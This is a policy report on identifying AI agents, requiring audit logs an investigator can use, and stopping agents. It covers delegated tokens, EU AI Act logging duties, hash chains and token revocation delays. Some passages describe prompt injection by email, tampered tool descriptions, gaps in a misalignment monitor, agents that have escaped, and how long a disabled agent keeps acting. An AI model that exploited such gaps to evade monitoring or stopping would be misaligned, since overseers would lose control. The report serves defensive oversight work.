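**A workload credential** identifies a running program. In the SPIFFE format, which Google's gateway also uses, it contains a name that identifies the organisation and the program. A companion system called SPIRE issues the credential after checking that the requesting program matches the details registered for that name, including the account it runs under and a fingerprint of its files. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the purchasing agent's credential just by requesting it. This part of the technology is mature. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new identity protocol for agents, reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production.

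**Mutual authentication** protects a connection by having the agent and the server each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. When a person visits a website, normally only the website presents a certificate. The proof covers a single connection. If a gateway stands between the agent and a tool, the agent's connection ends at the gateway, and the tool receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

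**A token bound to its holder** can carry the agent's identity past that point. Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it until it expires, but a holder-bound token works only with a private key that stays with the agent. The agent uses this key to sign the address, the time and a new random number for every request, so a thief who has only the token cannot make new requests.

With **delegated access**, the token also identifies the user. The purchasing agent sends its own credential and Maya's sign-in token to its identity provider, which checks both and issues a new token with separate fields for Maya and the agent. Some agents reuse the user's token instead, which leaves the recipient unable to tell the agent from the user.

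*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that the user also sign the delegation. One token describes the user, another describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do and when its authority ends. Maya's signature on the delegation token would stop anyone from inventing her consent. It would also help in a dispute, because the law can hold a company to a deal that a reasonable outsider believed it had authorised. With a signed delegation, the outsider could check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

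As with a level A signature on a telephone call, none of this shows whether the request itself is honest.

### Where a chain of agents loses the user

Maya's purchasing agent buys the desk by calling an agent run by a furniture broker, which pays the manufacturer through a payments company's tool. Assume that the two firms have agreed to accept each other's credentials and that the broker has an account with the payments company.

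| Party | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's firm | Maya signed in, and its agent called the broker's agent | What the broker's agent did next |
| Broker | The firm's agent called on Maya's behalf | That Maya wanted this particular desk |
| Payments company | The broker's agent requested a payment | That Maya or her firm requested anything |

The link to Maya is lost between the broker and the payments company. The broker's agent cannot pass on the token it received, because that token is valid only at the broker. Microsoft documents this restriction for its own system, in which every access token has one intended recipient. The broker's agent could ask its identity provider for a new token in Maya's name, but that provider has no account for her and no way to confirm that she agreed. The easy solution is for the agent to pay under its own identity. The payments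 company's records are then accurate but identify only the broker.

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service in such a chain trace a request back to a person. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had received several drafts. One ties an agent to its owner in dealings between two parties, but *AIP* notes that it does not extend to longer chains. Another still had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis.

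Maya's $450 limit is at risk too. No agent in a chain should be able to pass on more authority than it received. But editing one common type of signed token breaks its signature, so the purchasing agent can't narrow the token's permissions before passing it on. It would have to create a new token, which loses the cryptographic link to the original. The firms also have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one system records "furniture up to $450" and another records "standard purchases", no program can determine which is narrower.

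South and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the receiving agent restates its permissions in a structured form, and the user or the sending agent approves them before work begins. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it will read two named columns of one dataset and change nothing. This leaves a useful record of what the parties agreed, but the sender still has to trust the other firm to enforce the limits.

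*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on agent security, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the broker's agent hired four more agents, the last of them would have no proof that Maya had asked for a desk, even if all four had good credentials.

A law passed before a standard exists could simply require each firm to record the identity it received next to the identity it presented to the next firm. An investigator could then follow the records from the payments company to the broker and then to Maya's firm, much as the Industry Traceback Group traces a robocall. This would be slower than checking a token, but it would work even if every firm used a different identity system. The same duty should apply within a firm when an agent creates sub-agents, because ordinary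 tokens do not link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, as Chan and colleagues point out.

### Agents that appear to be something else

Many agents have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and the rest use credentials that belong to people. Microsoft's documentation shows how agents without their own identity can go unnoticed even in a company that has bought an identity service.

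The simplest case is an agent that uses an employee's password or a fixed key. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that a field in the company's logs marks events involving an agent identity. An agent signed in as an employee has no agent identity, so its actions should appear as the employee's. An agent with a fixed key for an outside service may leave no trace in Entra, because it never asks Entra for a token. Microsoft confirms that Entra's access policies do not apply to such an agent. An investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an employee's account that is active all night, one key in use on several machines, or activity at a service with no matching sign-in.

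Older agents are harder to distinguish from ordinary software. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, could register an agent as a service principal, the type of account Microsoft gives to any application. Some of these accounts have a tag that marks them as agents, but these accounts still fall under the same policies as all other applications. Microsoft now tells developers never to create or reuse a standard application account for an agent. It also warns that if companies block agent identities, their teams may go back to generic accounts, which make agents harder to find.

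Microsoft began automatically migrating older Copilot Studio agents to agent identities in September 2026, according to entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation and notices. A law should set a deadline for such migrations, given how long the exemption for old telephone equipment has lasted. Until older agents are migrated, a count of agent identities will understate the number of agents.

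Delegated access creates a subtler problem, because the agent has an identity but policies aimed at agent identities don't apply. In Microsoft's system, the subject of a delegated token is the user, so policies aimed at users apply instead. The company that lets only approved agents open its human resources files would not have its policy applied to an unapproved agent acting for an employee, which would be subject to the employee's rules. Microsoft's documentation has become more explicit about this during 2026, and entradiff records a clarification that selecting an agent identity in a policy does not cover delegated traffic.

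The token identifies the calling agent as well as the user, so the information needed to do better is available. Microsoft also offers a policy that blocks users from signing in to agents, which stops agents from acting on their behalf, but this is too broad for a company that wants to stop only one agent. A statute that requires providers to be able to restrict "an agent" should therefore specify that the restriction must hold whether the agent acts for itself or for a user.

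In Microsoft's third arrangement, an agent that works like a member of staff can have its own user account, with a mailbox and access to chat. Neither a policy for all users nor a policy for all agent identities includes these accounts, so an administrator who wrote both could reasonably but wrongly believe that they covered every user and agent.

The deployer's details can also go out of date. If a rule required a responsible person only at registration, the registry would gradually list more people who had left the company. Microsoft offers workflows that transfer an agent to a new human sponsor when the current one changes jobs or leaves. A preview feature disables an agent identity after 90 days without activity.

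### What six security agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents (CISA 2026). The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate 2026), recommends that developers give each agent a distinct cryptographic identity with its own keys, and that organisations give it only the privileges its task requires. It also recommends that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent or key that is not in it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. It says an agent should prove its identity again before each privileged action.

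The agencies give an example of why agents need narrow permissions as well as identities. A company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. Because the log attributes every action to a trusted agent, the company takes longer to notice.

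The guidance is only advice. Legislators could make parts of it mandatory, but they would need to word the law carefully. Microsoft's agent identities have no credentials of their own. A shared template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for each agent created from it. Compass Security, which tested the system in 2026, confirmed that it could add credentials only to the blueprint, and warned that a stolen credential might expose every agent created from that blueprint. A law that copied the guidance's phrase about each agent's own keys might therefore rule out the design of one of the three largest providers. Separate names are enough to tell agents apart in a log, but a law meant to limit the damage from a stolen credential should require separate keys, and legislators should expect Microsoft to object.

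The agencies were also writing for organisations that want to protect their own systems. Their advice would help a company find out which of its agents had misbehaved, but it does not establish how an outsider harmed by the agent would learn the company's name.

### Identifying the agent or the person

A rule could require every agent to carry the name of the person behind it, or only a number that somebody can connect to that person when there is good reason. The choice is fairly easy for a company's agent, because companies already register their names and have little claim to anonymity. Individuals' own agents raise a serious privacy objection.

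If a personal agent used the same ID number to book a clinic appointment, read news about a strike and write to a trade union, anyone who combined the three organisations' logs could learn a great deal about its user without knowing the user's name. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and suppress unusual ideas. Attackers could also use leaked logs to find agents worth hijacking. South and colleagues add that the identity provider can track an agent across every service where it signs in, even if the services share no data with each other.

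One reply is to use a different pseudonym for each service, so that the clinic and the union hold numbers that do not match. This protects the user well against the services, but it also hides a malicious agent that attacks both of them. Chan and colleagues give detecting such agents as one reason for having identifiers. The identity provider could still match the numbers, so investigators would depend on it and users would have to trust it.

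Credentials that users hold themselves reduce this dependence, because no central provider has to observe each use. They also let an agent disclose a single fact, for example that a real person is responsible for it, without revealing who. South and colleagues acknowledge that these systems need more work before they can match existing ones at tasks such as revocation, which is a considerable drawback for a government that wants to stop an agent quickly.

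The most practical reply is to disclose the user's identity on lawful request. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold this information and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They don't specify who could request it or on what grounds. A sensible rule would let any affected service learn the name of a company that deploys an agent, but require a court order or similar authority to name an individual deployer.

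Identifying agents by pseudonym need not delay an emergency response. A bank can block an agent by its pseudonym within seconds, and a provider can revoke the agent's credentials without anyone reading the user's file. The user's name becomes necessary later, when someone seeks compensation or a prosecutor brings charges. Requiring real names on every request would speed up the response very little and cause most of the loss of privacy.

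The replies do not fully answer the objection. A central database of everyone's agents would attract spies, as the telephone companies' interception systems did. Leaving the records with the firms that already verify their customers would limit the damage from any one breach, though it would slow tracing. Legal limits on disclosure also protect people only as well as the courts and officials who apply them, so a dissident may have good reason to refuse even a sealed record.

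Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. The case for it is strongest when a service already has to know its customers, as a bank does, because the agent's credential would reveal little that the bank did not already have. The case is weakest for an agent that only reads public web pages, which people can usually read without giving a name.

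## Requiring logs that an investigator can use

An agent's identity can lead an investigator to whoever is responsible for it, but the investigator needs a record of the agent's actions to find out what it did. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires logging for "high-risk" AI. This category mainly covers systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of the products listed in Annex I, such as lifts.

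### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help firms monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not specify whether each tool call by a hiring agent counts as an event.

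Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, applies to the "provider" of the system. In the Act, this is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. This report calls it the "seller", since the model provider and the platform provider may be different firms. The seller must keep the logs its system generates for a suitable period of at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the seller's or deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence over them.

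None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by its new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often change an agent's model and tools every few months, so sellers and regulators will probably disagree about which changes are significant.

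Many agents will never come under these articles. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission issued draft guidance in May on which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties will follow. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, and an agent that researches medical spending, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, probably isn't either. A logging rule for agents would need a broader trigger, such as the ability to spend money or change someone else's data.

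### Who controls a log on someone else's platform

Suppose an employer buys a hiring agent from a software company, which runs it on Google's platform. The log is on Google's servers, in the software company's account. The software company can read it, export it and usually delete it, so the log is most naturally under that company's control. The employer may see only the summaries the software company chooses to share. Google stores the log but is neither the seller nor the deployer, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require Google to keep it.

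The articles leave two further gaps. They cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates, so a defendant could argue that a gateway is a separate service whose log doesn't count. They also require that a system be able to log and that firms keep its logs, but they don't expressly require anyone to leave logging on. A regulator could reasonably reply that a duty to keep logs is pointless if logging can be turned off, but writing the requirement into the law would be safer.

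The European Union partly addressed the first gap in 2026 by strengthening a rule on suppliers. The seller of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any firm that supplies tools or services for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the seller needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. A software company could use this rule to get Google to promise to keep gateway logs for six months. But a small seller has little bargaining power with Google, and the rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

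A rule for agents could avoid the argument about control by giving each duty to the firm that can perform it. The platform provider would record every call that passes through its gateway and keep a basic record for six months, whatever settings the customer chose. The deployer would keep the instructions it gave the agent and the names of the people responsible. Each firm would have to hand over its own records when a regulator asked, even if the other also had a copy.

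### Fields that a useful log needs

Suppose the refund agent pays $450 ten times to the same fraudster. An investigator needs at least eight facts about each call to reconstruct what happened. The last column shows which of these facts Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* lists as part of a gateway log entry.

| Field | What it tells the investigator | In Google's gateway log |
|---|---|---|
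| Agent | Which of the company's agents made the call | No separate field |
| User | Whether the agent acted for a particular employee | No separate field |
| Time | The order of events | Yes |
| Tool | That the agent called the refund tool | Yes, for MCP calls |
| Parameters | The amount, order number and recipient | Only the tool's name |
| Policy decision | Whether the gateway allowed the call | Yes |
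| Result | Whether the payments company paid | Details of the web request |
| Shared identifier | Which entry in the payments company's log matches this one | A trace ID |

A log without call parameters would show ten permitted calls to the refund tool, but not that they all paid the same person. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that the important facts about an agent's action are usually in its parameters, such as who receives an email or how much money moves. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which makes controls for agents, but the refund example supports their point.

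Under MCP, the web server can mark a reply as successful even when the reply contains a tool's report that a refund failed. An investigator who relied on the server's status code could easily count a refund that never happened. To identify the agent, the investigator would probably have to combine the gateway log with a second Google log, which records IAP's access decisions.

Each record should also have a ninth field for the version of the policy that the gateway applied, which would help with older incidents. If the company lowered its refund limit from $500 to $400 in June, a $450 refund that the gateway allowed in May would look like a failure of the gateway. Oswal and Cadeddu's system avoids a similar problem by giving every definition of an action a permanent version number and noting that number in each record.

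The shared identifier matters most when several firms are involved. If Maya's purchasing agent attached a random number to its request for a desk, and the broker and the payments company each recorded that number, an investigator could match the three logs without any of the firms learning Maya's name. Every firm would have to pass the number on unchanged. A hostile agent could replace it, so the firms would still need to record the identities they receive and present.

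Legislators do not have to list every field themselves. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European logging standard, covers how to choose the events to log and how to store and protect the records. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), neither the draft nor the international standard it builds on was final in early June.

### What the platforms record and what customers can switch off

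Amazon's gateway could not send logs of individual calls until September 2025, when AWS (2025) added the option to send them to any of three AWS storage and monitoring services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* describes a default set of monitoring data for gateways, but this doesn't appear to include everything an investigator would want. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a December 2025 walkthrough by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, a developer had to enable the gateway's logs and choose a destination before looking up the policy engine's decisions. A sample log entry in another Classmethod post includes the time, the account, the gateway, a request number, a trace ID and an error message.

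Since July 2026, Amazon has sent an agent's traces, prompts and other logs to one place, according to Jinno (2026), in *[Update] I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace*. Before that, they went to separate places, and all the agents in an account shared one of them. The change makes it easier for an investigator to find one agent's records, but also easier for someone who wants to steal them.

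Microsoft's records start from its directory, where a sign-in log shows that an agent obtained a token for a service. A network log shows which web destinations the agent contacted. Neither log shows what the agent asked the service to do, so the investigator would need the service's own log to trace the $450.

The retention periods in the table are the long-standing defaults of each company's general logging service. Customers can extend the two 30-day periods, in Microsoft's case by copying the records elsewhere.

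| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Gateway request log | Gateway log | Sign-in and network logs |
| Usual retention | 30 days | No expiry | 30 days for paying customers |
| Customer's choices | Retention period, tracing, some audit logs | Whether and where to send logs, expiry date | Copies for longer storage |

With these defaults, only Amazon's records would last six months, and only if the customer had enabled them. Keeping records for thirty days would not have been enough for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI recorded it 54 days after it happened and told the Australian agency 29 days after that.

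Customers can also leave much of the detail out of their logs. According to Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging*, these logs start only when the customer turns them on. Tracing in Google's gateway, which follows a request from one service to the next, is also off by default. For busy systems, Google recommends tracing only 1% or 0.1% of requests to save money. If the gateway picked requests at random, the chance of tracing at least one of the ten fraudulent refunds would be about 10% at the higher rate (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 1% at the lower. Sampling is sensible for finding slow connections, but a rule that accepted sampled traces as audit logs would leave most small frauds unrecorded.

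A deployer that runs its own gateway has even more freedom. agentgateway's *View and customize access logs* explains how the operator of this open-source gateway can write a filter to select which requests are recorded. The filter has ordinary uses, such as omitting routine checks that a server is running, but a dishonest deployer could also use it to omit every call to one destination. A law should therefore prohibit filters and sampling for the basic record and require a separate entry whenever someone changes the logging settings.

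### The size of the logs and the cost of keeping content

Suppose a platform provider runs 10,000 agents, each making 500 tool calls a day, and that a basic record of a call takes 2 kilobytes. The provider would store

10,000 × 500 × 2 KB = 10 GB a day,

or about 1.8 terabytes in six months. That would fit on a single hard drive. If each record also included the content of the request and reply, it might take 50 kilobytes. The daily total would then be 250 gigabytes, and the six-month total about 46 terabytes.

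Storage would be cheap. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing six months of basic records would cost about $37 a month, and storing six months of full records about $915. Loading data into a searchable logging service costs more. At 50 cents per gigabyte, it would cost $5 a day for the basic records and $125 for the full ones. A provider with 10,000 agents could afford this, so cost is a weak objection to keeping basic records.

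Privacy is a better reason not to keep everything. The extra 48 kilobytes could contain a patient's letter, a job applicant's history or the terms of an unsigned contract. Businesses would also worry about trade secrets. The full logs of a retailer's agent might show what the retailer pays its suppliers, and the retailer may not want them stored on servers owned by Amazon, a competitor. If a deployer would otherwise have deleted the content within days, a law requiring it to keep the content would create the risk.

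EU law doesn't fully resolve the conflict. datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for companies' retention schedules. But data-protection law takes precedence over the minimum, and it generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The text could therefore support either a company that wants to delete logs early or a regulator that wants the company to wait.

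Logs can protect privacy by recording the names of parameters without their values. Oswal and Cadeddu's system does this when an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, because nobody has decided which of its values are safe to keep. The database table has no column for values, so staff can't store them by mistake. But for a refund, an investigator would see the words "amount" and "recipient" without the actual sum or who would receive it, and so would have no way of spotting fraud.

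A better compromise would require the basic record to include a few specific values, such as the amount and recipient of a payment or the number of files an agent deletes. For everything else, the gateway could store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data that changes if the data changes at all. The deployer would keep the content, and if it later produced a letter, an investigator could calculate the letter's hash and confirm that the agent had sent that letter. The gateway should mix a secret random number into each hash. Otherwise, anyone could work out a short value, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility.

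The drawback is that a deployer could destroy the content and leave only a hash, from which nobody could recover the original letter. The law could require deployers to keep the content of riskier actions for a shorter period, such as 90 days, and longer if a regulator asks. That would just have covered the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's message to the Australian agency.

### Making changes to a log detectable

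A complete log is of little use if its owner can rewrite it. Oswal and Cadeddu object that companies usually write, store and display the logs used as evidence of their own behaviour. They consider this adequate for fixing faults but not for settling disputes. The objection clearly holds for a deployer's own log. It applies less to a platform provider's log in a dispute between a deployer and its victim, because the provider has less to hide. But if the victim alleges that the gateway let through a call it should have refused, the provider's log is also a record of its own conduct. OpenAI was both model provider and deployer in its two most serious incidents, so investigators had no neutral party's log to compare with OpenAI's.

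A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3, hash of entry 2),

where H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone changes a refund in entry 2 from $450 to $45, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

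Oswal and Cadeddu's system also signs each entry with a private key, so an outsider who broke into the database could not forge a new chain. They acknowledge that an insider with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who already had a copy of the old chain could then prove the tampering.

With outside timestamps, someone independent holds that proof. Once an hour, for instance, the provider could send its latest hash to a timestamping company or a regulator, which would record when it arrived. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so the provider would send 768 bytes a day, and the hashes would reveal nothing about the agents. An insider could still alter entries written since the last timestamp, but changes to earlier entries would be detectable.

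The chain also lets the deployer delete private content without damaging the evidence. If the chain contains only the hash of a letter, the deployer can erase the letter when its retention period ends, and the later entries will still match.

None of this makes the original entries true. If a gateway records a false amount, the log will preserve it, and a chain can't reveal a call that nobody recorded. Signing also takes time. If the gateway waits for a signature before each action, requests queue up, but if it signs afterwards, someone could change the record unnoticed in the short period before it is signed. The law should set a maximum delay for signing.

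The checking software can fail too. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a verifier in their own system that checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also had to fix how exported logs indicated whether they were complete. Their system has run only in a few private pilots, and they give no measurements of how well it works, but their account of these faults is still useful to a regulator. An inspector should occasionally insert a damaged entry to see whether the verifier raises an alarm, and should run the verifier on a computer that the provider doesn't control.

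### What a network log cannot show

Google Cloud describes the gateway's records as coming from the network layer, so they show the traffic between an agent and other services but not why the model chose an action. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions to issue ten refunds, the outgoing calls would look the same as if an employee had requested them. The investigator would need the email and the text that entered the model, which the deployer or the model provider may have. A model's written reasoning can provide clues, but it is not a reliable account of what caused the output.

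A faulty component can be equally hard to detect. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of an attacker who alters a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call. This can change the agent's behaviour without changing any code. The agent would still prove its identity and request only permitted actions, so the log would be accurate but wouldn't reveal that the agent was compromised. Recording the model's version and a hash of each tool description would help an investigator notice the change.

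A gateway's log omits actions taken outside the gateway, such as a call made with a fixed key. An investigator who finds no entry for a refund therefore can't tell whether the agent issued it by another route or didn't issue it at all. The payments company's log could show which happened, so a logging duty that covered only gateways would leave some gateway records hard to interpret.

Harm can also come from several agents that each behave normally. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If two firms' purchasing agents kept outbidding each other, for example, each firm's log would contain a series of permitted bids, and an investigator would need both logs to see what had driven up the price.

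### Three ways to give a regulator access

A regulator could ask for logs when it needs them, rely on firms to report incidents, or receive logs continuously. The AI Act uses the first two methods.

Article 21, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires a seller to give an authority access to logs after a reasoned request, again only if the seller controls them. This keeps most records out of government hands, but the authority has to know whom to ask and has to ask before the logs expire. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has a useful additional power over some systems, mainly those whose seller also developed the underlying model. It can order a firm to retain whatever data the Office considers necessary to check compliance, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. An order to preserve an agent's logs should be quick to obtain because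 it discloses nothing, while an order to hand over the content of those logs should require more justification.

Incident reports alert a regulator to cases it didn't know to ask about. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the seller and then the authorities. The seller generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Such deadlines are weak because they start only when a firm notices the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, so a 15-day deadline would not have produced a report before August.

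A continuous feed wouldn't depend on firms noticing, but it would be enormous. If each of the 50 million agents registered with Microsoft made 500 calls a day, the basic records alone would total 50 terabytes a day. Few regulators could search that much data properly. The feed would also let officials follow the work of millions of people who are not under suspicion, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

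The best arrangement is probably for the regulator to get logs on request, with fast preservation orders and mandatory incident reports. The regulator would continuously receive only the hourly hashes, which would let it check that nobody had altered the logs without having to hold them all itself.

### Rebuilding a staged incident

A regulator can test a logging rule before relying on it. One team would set up a refund agent, a broker's agent and a payments tool at three cooperating firms, with invented customers and money. The team would stage an incident containing, say, twenty facts for investigators to find. A malicious email would hijack the refund agent, which would issue ten refunds of $450 and pass one task to the broker's agent. The refund agent would also make one payment with a fixed key, bypassing the gateway. Afterwards, someone with administrator rights would change an amount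 in the log.

A second team that knew none of this would request logs from each firm as it would in a real case. The firms' staff could hand over records but not explain them. The team would have to identify the agent and its deployer, put the calls in order, trace the money and state which policy had allowed each payment. It would also have to say what it could not establish.

The regulator would count how many of the twenty facts the investigators found, how long they took and how often they were confidently wrong. Some rounds should contain no misconduct, to check whether they blame an innocent deployer.

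Each kind of failure would suggest a different change to the rule. If the investigators found ten refunds but not the recipient, the basic record would need more parameters. If they could not follow the records past the broker, the firms would need a better shared identifier. If they missed the altered amount, the hashes or the verifier would need fixing. The investigators could find the payment that bypassed the gateway only by noticing that a payment in the payments company's log had no matching gateway record.

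The investigators should try each case first with the 2-kilobyte records and then with the 50-kilobyte ones. If the longer records don't help them find more of the twenty facts, there is no good reason for the law to require firms to keep the content.

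## Requiring a way to stop an agent

An audit log helps an investigator after an agent has caused harm, but limiting ongoing harm requires a way to stop the agent. Legislators often call this a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant in dangerous conditions.

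An agent rarely has a single point where it can be shut off. Its model, program and tools may each run on a different company's servers. The law must specify where the stop happens and how quickly, regardless of who has the legal authority to order it.

### Six places to stop an agent

If the refund agent starts paying a fraudster, someone could intervene at any of the six places listed in the table. One is the runtime, the program that passes the agent's instructions to the model and carries out the tool calls the model proposes.

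| Place | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Model provider | The agent's next decision | Tool calls the runtime has already received |
| Runtime | Deployer or cloud host | The agent's program | Sub-agents and scheduled tasks on other systems |
| Credential | Deployer or identity provider | New sign-ins | Use of existing tokens and fixed keys |
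| Gateway | Platform provider or deployer | Calls that pass through it | Calls by any other route |
| Account | Model provider or cloud host | Everything the customer runs there | Agents under other accounts or at other firms |
| Receiving service | The bank, shop or website | Requests to that service | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

OpenAI can stop some of the agents that companies run on its models by cutting off the model's output. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a monitoring system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can block the conversation if the agent seems to be misinterpreting its instructions in a consequential task, such as deleting data. For some types of request, OpenAI can alert the customer but does not stop the agent. For requests made through its Chat Completions interface, it does neither.

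The monitor doesn't hold each action for approval, so a refund may go through before the monitor flags it. Blocking the conversation doesn't reverse the refund. OpenAI also cannot prevent the customer's runtime from sending a tool call that the model has already proposed, so it tells customers to stop sending actions from a blocked conversation. The confirmation a customer receives means only that OpenAI has registered the block, not that the agent has stopped.

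Stopping an agent at the runtime leaves a different gap. If the refund agent has scheduled a payment for midnight with an outside bank, ending the agent's program at noon won't cancel that payment.

When an agent works through a browser, the firm running the receiving service may be the only one that can end its access quickly. After a user signs in, many websites issue their own session token to keep the browser signed in. Microsoft acknowledges that its identity service cannot directly revoke these tokens, so the website has to do it.

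Each place also allows narrower and broader interventions. A cloud host could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that would end the incident. To find it, officials need to know where the harmful activity comes from, which firm controls the relevant mechanism and how to contact that firm. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, officials may need several broad measures at once.

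### Why a disabled agent can keep acting

Disabling an agent's identity may not stop the agent, because the services receiving its requests may not detect the change. Microsoft says these services should check who issued the agent's token, which service the token is for and when it expires, but these checks would not reveal that an administrator had disabled the agent ten minutes earlier.

According to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, a deactivated ordinary application can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire. Microsoft can also disable an application for all its customers at once, which a regulator might want it to do, but Microsoft describes this, too, as a block on new tokens.

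What happens when an agent is disabled is less clear. Microsoft says that disabling an agent identity prevents it from receiving tokens, but its instructions don't mention tokens the agent already has. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that Entra rechecks its access policies when an agent requests a token, which usually happens when the old one expires. Microsoft's directory stores an agent identity as a type of application account, so it is safest to assume that a disabled agent can keep acting for as long as its token lasts, which is one hour by default.

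Microsoft has a partial remedy called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, the identity provider notifies the services that accept its tokens, which can then reject them before they expire. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the method builds on a standard from OpenID, an industry body, so other identity providers could offer it too. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says that revocation should be nearly immediate but may take up to 15 minutes.

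The remedy covers few of the services an agent might use. For software identities, it works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to customers' data in Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Developers must opt in, and Microsoft doesn't list agent identities among the supported accounts. A disabled refund agent could therefore keep using a token for an outside payments company until the token expired.

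Independent accounts are also cautious. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) points out that early revocation depends on a marker in the token, which Microsoft's own applications have but other companies' may not. A few days later, the same publication's *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) looked more closely at coverage across Microsoft's office services and concluded that the picture was "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's version.

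Relying on early revocation can also make its failures worse. Because Microsoft relies on notifications to end these sessions, it allows users' tokens to last for up to 28 hours. If an agent with delegated access held such a token and the notification never arrived, it could keep acting for more than a day. Microsoft tried giving everyone shorter-lived tokens, but found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

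Deleting the agent is not faster. Microsoft warns that it may take hours or days to remove agents after an administrator deletes their blueprint, the template that holds their credentials. Those agents probably can't get new tokens in the meantime, but an official checking the directory could still find them listed.

### Counting the actions before a stop takes effect

The full delay has four parts:

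delay = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token life.

Detection is the time it takes to notice a problem. Microsoft looks for signs such as a jump in sign-ins or an agent contacting systems it doesn't normally use. Decision is the time people take to judge whether the alarm is real. At OpenAI, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Propagation is the time the order to stop the agent takes to reach every system that has to enforce it.

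If an agent acts every two seconds and its token has a full 60 minutes left, it can take 1,800 more actions after an administrator disables its identity. If the administrator disables it at a random point in the token's 60-minute lifetime, the agent can take 900 more actions on average.

OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a much shorter delay for the company's own research, where an internal system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. At the same rate, an agent could take about 17 more actions in that time.

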